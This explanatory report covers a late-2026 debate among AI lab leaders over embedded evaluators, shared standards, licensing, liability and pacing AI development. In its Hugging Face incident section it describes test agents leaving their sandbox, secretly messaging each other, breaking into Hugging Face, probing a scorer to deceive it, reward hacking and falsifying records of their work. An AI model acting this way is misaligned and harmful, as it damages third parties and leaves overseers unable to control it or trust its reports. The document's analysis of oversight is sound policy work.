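# AI Industry Leaders on Independent Oversight, Shared Safety Standards and Market Alternatives to Regulation

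## How the dispute arose and what it is about

In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies disagreed publicly over who should check that their most capable systems are safe. Some asked for outside inspectors and binding national rules. Others answered that every company already has reason to take care, since customers abandon products they cannot trust and courts make manufacturers pay for the damage their products cause. The argument centres on frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the worry is about agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software.

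### The companies and the people

Five of the seven companies below are frontier labs. Microsoft and Nvidia matter here mainly as suppliers, although Microsoft builds models as well.

| Company | Person | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Access to its Claude models |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | ChatGPT and access to the GPT models behind it |
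| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chairman | Gemini models, which its parent Alphabet sells alongside advertising and cloud services |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Advertising on its social networks; the Muse models and agent |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, founder | Grok models |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive | Business software and cloud services (computing power for rent) |
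| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | The chips on which labs train and run models |

All of them have a financial stake in the outcome. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that presents itself as the more careful of the two, and both companies are now preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Nvidia, worth US$5.2 trillion according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not*, sells more chips when labs train more models. The most prominent voice outside the companies is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until May, and his past investments include SpaceX.

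### The Hugging Face incident

The dispute began with an accident during a safety test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. A lab needs these measurements to decide what safeguards a model should have, and to get them OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

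OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But agents found an unsanctioned way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets.

Two accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, who had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, which together posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents later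 took part in the attack. The agents divided the work among themselves, with one issuing hundreds of assignments and some risking failure at their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

METR's team relied largely on the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem, to judge what drove them. The team concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, and much less at stealing answer keys. Many agents could already produce the flag by a shortcut. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the break-in could not have raised any scores.

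OpenAI's own explanation, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), puts more weight on ordinary cheating. It lists four patterns:

- reward hacking, which means completing a task in an unintended way to collect the reward, in this case by searching online for solutions;
- persistence on tasks that looked impossible;
- unauthorised communication;
- agents adopting goals from other agents.

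Evidence for persistence comes from the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% of which were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they expected of the scorer, so the two explanations overlap a good deal. The difference in emphasis still matters because an agent that looks up answers is gaming a test, while agents that study the scorer and try to falsify the records of their own work, as METR found them doing, are undermining people's ability to supervise them. METR's team found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. It also warned that the volume of material had forced it to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so its counts are best read as estimates.

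According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent left the first stray message on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it, wiping the message board without realising what it was, and the tests resumed. The attack on Hugging Face began in earnest on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked the breach to its agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

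OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that summer, about a week apart, that models had escaped testing environments and got into real computer systems, and both companies paused some of their evaluations.

### September 2026

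On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on the social network X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. Coxon accused both companies of putting competition with each other and with foreign companies ahead of safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are meant to make the product sound powerful, but Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

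Evan Hubinger's reply may deserve more attention than Coxon's resignation. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research into making models act as their developers and users intend. He answered that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon was leaving and could be called disaffected, but Hubinger was still in charge of the work in question.

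That week, OpenAI published a long statement in favour of mandatory national safety requirements, and Huang suggested at a conference in San Francisco that labs were stressing security dangers because they were about to sell security products.

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on Saturday 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a more capable swarm with the same faults might do. He conceded that the incident had hurt no one and cost little, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds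 of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside every lab, followed by coordination among companies and then among governments.

Endorsements came within hours. Altman reposted the essay with the words "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to TimesLIVE, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Nadella gave qualified support the next day.

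Sacks accused the labs of presenting self-interest as altruism. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation a cartel. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, said that a handful of labs could not solve AI safety behind closed doors. Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac collected these reactions in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Nvidia is one of the sharpest critics of new rules, and they point out that it had agreed earlier in the month to buy Hugging Face for US$12.9 billion.

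Trump, speaking in Ireland on 13 September, said the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 15 September Zuckerberg posted his own reply, rejecting a coordinated slowdown and leaving each lab to set a safe pace for itself. Huang said at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* that Amodei had spoken earlier from the same stage. Abroad, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen backed calls for a pause, while China's state-backed Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

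### Five tools

The leaders argue over a small set of instruments, and they often use one word for several of them.

A **capability test** measures what a model can do. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can break into software. It does not test whether the model would do so unasked or whether the lab would notice, and running the test caused the harm in July.

An **audit** checks a company's conduct against a stated requirement. If a lab has promised to monitor its agents during every test, an auditor would ask whether the monitoring was running, who read the alerts and what they did next. A lab could report its test results accurately and still fail the audit. Amodei is asking for something close to an audit, along with tests of the models, when he says that evaluators should verify whether a lab keeps its safety commitments.

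A **standard** is a written requirement that several companies can follow. Without one, an auditor can only hold each lab to its own promises. Hassabis has proposed a body to develop common tests, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them.

A **licence** is permission that a company must hold before it may act, for instance before it trains or releases a model. The burden of proof falls on the company, and the decision comes before any harm. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, expressed the same principle when he said that companies must prove their services safe for citizens to operate in the European Union. The stage at which a licence is required matters, because one required only for public release would not have covered the model that drove the July incident, which was for internal use only.

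**Liability** lets a company act without prior approval but makes it pay, through a court judgment or a settlement, if it causes harm. The prospect of paying is supposed to make the company careful. Huang has this in mind when he says that governments should first apply the laws that already exist on cybersecurity and damage.

### Four questions that news reports run together

Headlines in September sorted the leaders into those for a slowdown and those against it. That sorting hides at least four separate questions:

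1. Should people from outside a lab check what it does?
2. Should labs follow shared safety standards?
3. Should the law make either of these compulsory?
4. Should development slow down?

Zuckerberg's position shows why these questions need to be kept apart. Most reports presented him as the leader who broke with the others, and on the fourth question he did, by refusing to join a coordinated slowdown. But *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in the same post he called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asked for a larger and more diverse set of them. On the first question, he is therefore closer to Amodei than the headlines suggest, although hiring evaluators for chosen projects is a much smaller concession than giving them free access to the whole company. Nor does he object to delay itself.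 According to The Straits Times, Meta held back its Muse agent from April to September to work on safety and security. He rejects the idea that a lab should wait for its rivals to agree before it slows down.

Sacks accepts a voluntary slowdown but opposes a compulsory one. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he told the labs to "go ahead" because they set the frontier and can slow it whenever they like. He said that making regulation a condition of a slowdown would look like blackmail. Altman wants federal requirements but sees no need to wait for them before starting. According to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Musk supports outside checks but doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge the models, so he would let competitors examine each other's models for a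 week or two before release.

The questions are connected through competition law. A single lab can slow down or invite evaluators in on its own, but rival companies that agree to limit how fast they improve their products may break competition law, which exists largely to stop such agreements. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A joint slowdown may therefore need the government's permission even if no law ever requires labs to slow down. This is why antitrust exemptions, which allow competitors to make agreements that the law might otherwise forbid, came up so early in an argument about safety.

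## The case for mandatory testing and evaluators inside the labs

Amodei reached his present position in stages. In 2025 he asked only that labs publish how they test their models and report serious incidents. In June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous release. By September he was asking for outside evaluators inside every lab, and in November he outlined a law that would limit how quickly AI systems may build their own successors. OpenAI changed its position later and now asks for many of the same federal requirements, but it leaves more to agreement among the labs.

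### From disclosure to a power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he once wanted so little regulation. In 2023 and 2024 he already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or escape human control in ways that threatened everyone. But he did not know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them, and he feared that a law written too early would make companies do pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety rules it sets for itself. Amodei writes that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort can easily go to the ones that turn out to matter very little. Correcting a statute also takes much longer than rewriting a company policy.

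He therefore supported transparency laws, and Anthropic backed such bills in California, New York and Illinois. The plan was to collect evidence first, then legislate narrowly against the risks that proved real.

Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, provided the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its legislative proposal, the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei expects biological risks to follow and perhaps, soon after, systems that act dangerously on their own.

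Amodei's model for regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Aeroplanes, like cars and drugs, are useful but can kill many people if badly designed, so manufacturers must pass technical tests before selling them. Amodei wants frontier models to be tested and audited too, and the government to be able to stop or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's existing executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

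The legislative proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps that go into training. The developer must also earn more than US$500 million from AI or spend more than US$1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to deal with four risks:

- help with making biological weapons;
- help with large-scale cyberattacks;
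- loss of control, when a system acts outside its developer's control;
- automated research and development on AI itself, which could make the other three dangers worse.

Developers would publish regular risk reports and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Amodei wants a qualified third party to test each model. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, which he calls "regulatory markets". He admits that regulators often know too little to make good decisions about a complicated industry, and private evaluators may find it easier to hire people who understand the models. Anthropic's summary also calls for independent evaluation, but describes it as a published review of the developer's own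 tests and risk reports. This is a weaker check because the reviewer depends heavily on the tests that the developer chose to run.

A power to block products is open to abuse, so Amodei would confine it to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His complaint is a little unfair to the June proposal, which does name safeguards, although designing ones that work is much harder.

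The comparison with aviation also has a technical weakness. Engineers understand fairly well why aircraft fail, and they can test a wing until it breaks. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody yet knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that approving models one at a time would let companies continue as before "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If they are right, a regulator could follow the aviation procedure and still certify a dangerous model.

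### How embedded evaluation is supposed to work

A power to block releases would not have covered the internal test behind the July attack. The first step of Amodei's September plan addresses this gap by putting outside evaluators inside the labs.

Each frontier lab would give a team from an organisation such as METR continuing access to its systems and staff, much as employees have. Most outside testing is far more limited. An evaluator typically receives a nearly finished model, has a fixed period to examine it, and learns about the lab's internal practices from what the lab chooses to explain.

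With this access, the evaluators would check whether the lab follows the safety practices it claims to follow in training, deployment and daily operations. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they can do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". They would also help to assess alignment, and he wants them to examine the training process as well as the finished model. Models pick up habits during training, such as cheating on their tasks, and evaluators who see only the finished model may miss a habit that it does not show in their tests.

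Evaluators would also report incidents. If a regulator or the public received the reports, they could put pressure on managers who preferred to carry on despite an incident. If only the lab's management received them, the evaluators would amount to a second internal safety team.

In the Hugging Face incident, an evaluator embedded under the scheme might have heard about the agents' stray messages in May, well before the attack, and would have had every reason to investigate them. But access would not have guaranteed that the evaluator understood the messages, since OpenAI's own security staff unknowingly wiped the message board.

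Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. A bank's published accounts can look sound while its lending gets worse, and a supervisor who is there every week may notice before depositors lose money. However, bank supervisors act for a public authority. The bank cannot remove them, and the authority can order it to change its practices. An evaluator from a nonprofit enters a lab by invitation, on terms the lab has agreed to, and could lose access for being too critical. To address this, Amodei asks governments to require every frontier lab to accept embedded evaluators.

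Anthropic committed to the scheme without waiting for its rivals. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator thezvi doubts that the labs are granting the full access they promised, since they have trade secrets to protect.

Embedded evaluators could also confirm that each lab was keeping its side of an agreement, which is why Amodei puts them first in his plan. Labs cannot see into each other's data centres, so if Anthropic promised to delay a training run, OpenAI could not tell whether it had done so and would have little reason to slow down itself.

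### Why a lab would not slow down alone

Calls for a pause go back to 2023, and Amodei thought they made little sense then because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong in training. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He would also use the time for more testing, more careful day-to-day operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

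A lab could do all of this alone, but it would put itself at a disadvantage. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A lab that stopped for half a year could fall behind all its main competitors and lose customers to them. The world would be no safer from the most capable models, because another company would have built them.

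Anthropic would also lose influence over the other labs, which Amodei considers important to a "race to the top" in which rivals adopt its responsible practices. Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Amodei also writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

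This is a market argument, and Amodei himself compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. It brings him closer to Zuckerberg and Huang than the September headlines suggested. He disagrees with them about how much competition can achieve, and his own example helps show why. The practice of embedding evaluators spreads easily, and Altman promised within hours to match Anthropic's commitment, but a slowdown does not spread this way because a rival that declines to copy it gains ground.

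Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field. thezvi argues that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to better safety, which does more harm than good if even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. The evidence from hiring is also weaker than it looks, since applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think the company wants to hear about.

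On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted it. Six weeks is roughly half the gap between leading labs, if that gap is about three months, so a lab can evidently slow down a little on its own. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, raising US$81 billion, and WPXI reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. There is no sign in the share price that investors punished the company for the delay, though one day's trading is too little to show what they thought of it.

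For a longer slowdown, Amodei wants the other labs to slow down too. In the second step of his September plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which would require government help with competition law. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for an agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Meanwhile, he would keep advanced chips out of China so that America does not lose its lead by slowing down.

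Amodei cites SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile forces, as a precedent for an agreed speed limit. The same column objects that satellites can count missiles, but that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only in countries that let them in.

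### The November proposal

The November essay turns these ideas into an outline for legislation, which would have at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
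3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them.
4. **Speed limits on recursive self-improvement.** A new model would have to wait before it could help to build its successor.
5. **Pacing.** A lab could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The new rules would go much further than the June proposal, which focused on release. They would apply while a model was still inside the lab, and the government could stop a company from training a model at all.

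The speed limit is the most original part of Amodei's proposed law. Labs can now use each new model immediately to build the next, and Amodei wants to keep people involved in this loop. The law would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which staff and evaluators could study a new model before it worked on a successor. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the period, and Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its most advanced new models, with an exemption for safety work.

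Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods are too short. He says in a comment carried by Common Dreams that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". METR's recent work at Anthropic gives his view some support. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, its researchers estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the gain to help from AI. A waiting period spaces out the generations of models, but it does not limit how much more capable each generation can be than the last. The fifth element would impose that limit, but it depends on thresholds that nobody has yet set.

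Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. They have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first, sees great benefits in AI, and believes people can build it safely. thezvi accepts that the first reason matters but says Amodei does not explain the last, though much depends on it.

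In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei would keep existing liability in full alongside the proposed law, so a company that had complied with every safety rule could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. He would also let states set stricter rules than the federal government in most areas. He writes that liability alone is not enough, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. This partly answers Karpf (2026), who agreed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should police itself and why anyone should entrust so much power to the head of the company that was winning.

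Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, likes much of the essay but does not believe that Anthropic will act on it. According to Bullock, as reported by Common Dreams, the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden certain state laws and allowed the government to block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Both provisions conflict with what Amodei now proposes. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock suggests that this promise would be easy to test by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

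### OpenAI's case

OpenAI called for binding rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. He said fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that companies should not pursue it until they could do so safely. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

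Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described this as a reversal. OpenAI said the recent jump in capabilities had led it to support some California bills it had not endorsed before. The company was also under pressure, as Reuters had just reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication earlier in the year.

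The proposed federal framework includes common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and rules for reporting incidents. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026), labs would also have to pass evaluations before deploying a model. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) adds that the rules would apply to a small group of well-funded labs, but not to start-ups or independent researchers. OpenAI also wanted to define the conditions under which labs should slow down or stop. It presented voluntary standards among labs as a way to supplement government oversight, not replace it.

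Altman had already made similar remarks. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs had signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Fist and Khan recount in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that on the same day Altman told an interviewer "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". When he endorsed Amodei's September essay, he said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that he backed pacing and embedded evaluators, but not all of Amodei's plan.

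On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Amodei wants time to align models properly, while Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could end up outside human control if it were far beyond our understanding. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

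Thresholds need a yardstick, and OpenAI suggests perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words. A model that gave every correct word a one-in-twenty chance would score 20, and a better predictor would score lower. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.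 Outsiders also cannot verify the figures, because OpenAI calculates them on its own internal code.

The first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. That is a sensible place to start, because METR's investigators could have learned much less about the July attack from agents that hid their reasoning.

### Where the two companies differ

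Altman thinks labs can begin without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and Amodei partly agrees. Amodei wrote in September that companies should set standards voluntarily while the law catches up, and Anthropic has since acted alone on evaluators, waiting periods and its own training schedule. But competition law makes him more doubtful about joint limits on capabilities, which Altman and Brockman's plan depends on.

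The larger difference is over who has final authority. Under Amodei's November outline, the law would set the limits and the government could stop a lab that exceeded them. Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed among the labs, and Diario TI points out that their proposal gives governments no specific role. They do not say what the first limit should be, who would verify that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. OpenAI has not withdrawn its September request for federal rules, so its November proposal may be meant to accompany them. On its own, though, the proposal would leave each lab to trust the others' figures.

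OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In the proposal described by People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, it argues that common standards would keep careful labs from being at a disadvantage. Amodei makes the same argument for coordination. Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to supply the missing information about rivals' standards.

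The companies also disagree about what regulation should cover. Anthropic's June proposal relies on computing power and company size, which are easy to measure before anyone tests the model. But a developer might build a dangerous model with little computing power and fall below the threshold. OpenAI wants rules based on what models can do. That is closer to the danger, but a regulator would have to test a model to find out whether the rules applied to it.

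### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the case for binding rules needs seven premises. Opponents attack them at different points:

1. **AI is speeding up its own development, and safety work may not keep up.** METR's findings at Anthropic support the first half. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, see substantial uncertainty about full automation but favour preparing for it now.
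2. **More capable systems with the faults seen in July could cause a catastrophe.** Trump denies this, and Huang suspects the labs of playing up the danger.
3. **Extra time would reduce the risk substantially.** Sanders and Yoon doubt that a modest slowdown would buy enough.
4. **Competition prevents a lab from slowing down for long on its own.** Sacks and Zuckerberg deny this and say that each lab can choose its own pace. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that they are right about short pauses.
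5. **Liability and customer pressure cannot make up for this.** Huang and Zuckerberg disagree, and this is the centre of the case against new rules.
6. **Outsiders can tell whether a lab is behaving safely.** Zuckerberg accepts that independent evaluators are useful. Musk doubts that officials know enough to judge, and Westover and Sheffield doubt that anyone can yet judge how dangerous a model will become.
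7. **The government would use a power to block models responsibly.** Le Pogam rejects this outright, and Amodei's own safeguards against favouritism show that he takes the worry seriously.

Some of the proposals don't depend on all seven assumptions. Embedded evaluators are worthwhile if outsiders can learn something useful that a lab would otherwise miss or keep to itself. The case for a legal limit on the pace of AI research depends on nearly all seven. Anyone who believes that labs can slow down on their own, or that the threat of lawsuits will make them, has little reason to accept such a limit.

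## The case for an industry standards body

Demis Hassabis shares Amodei's view that competition pushes labs to build models faster than anyone can understand them, but he wants a private organisation, funded by the industry and supervised by the government, to test the models. He published the plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), he stopped running Google's AI work in August, now chairs Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy.

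Hassabis had been briefing officials and other lab leaders for months when a clash in June made his case easier to make. The Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without a set procedure. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A lab can plan around a known test with a known deadline, so even a company that doubts the gravest risks might prefer his plan to sudden orders. Critics cited in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* replied that the plan might leave Washington with the same power to block models and a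 smoother process for using it.

### How the body would test a model

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class", regardless of which country it came from or whether its developer let anyone download it. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

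A lab would share a frontier-class model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would measure how much the model could help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious threats, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. It would also test agents for deception and for attempts to get around their safeguards. Hassabis would also have it check for some good practices, such as reasoning in text that people can read. If a serious weakness was found after release, the lab would work with the body to fix it.

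At first the body would write its tests with the labs' help. Later it would write its own and keep them secret from the labs, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about once a quarter and replacing those that have become outdated or too easy.

Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, and Hassabis expects the prestige of the "frontier" label to attract them. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before release in the American market. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests had met this standard, or on what evidence. A lab that disliked the results could therefore keep disputing the tests, and the body would stay voluntary until the dispute ended.

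Access to the American market is also the only means Hassabis offers for bringing in foreign developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards* questions why Chinese companies would submit to an American body, particularly since China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries. Downloadable models are even harder to control this way, because a ban could stop a developer from selling one in the United States but would do little about copies already on people's computers. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous capabilities could exist in open-source models that no government controls. His market rule is therefore weakest against one of the dangers he most wants to address, although he also expects the major labs' private models to be dangerous.

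A test before release would not cover accidents inside a lab, and neither would the power to block releases in Amodei's June proposal. Hassabis would encourage frontier labs to keep strong internal security, vet key staff and fund safety research, but he describes these as best practices, not requirements. Amodei's embedded evaluators would fill part of this gap. Hassabis seems to see the two plans as compatible, since he endorsed Amodei's September essay and linked it to his own proposal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

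If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Hassabis covers this in half a sentence, although it would be the body's most consequential power and would raise difficult questions of competition law.

### What FINRA does

Hassabis's model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches daily trading for manipulation and settles disputes. Brokers that deal with the public have to belong, so they cannot escape the rules by resigning.

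The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and could intervene if FINRA were too lenient with its members.

Hassabis's proposal keeps FINRA's industry funding, private staff and federal supervision, but postpones compulsory participation, which gives FINRA much of its power. Much of FINRA's work is checking how firms behave, which is close to an audit, whereas Hassabis's body would mainly test what products can do. In that respect, his body looks more like the aviation regulator that Amodei has in mind.

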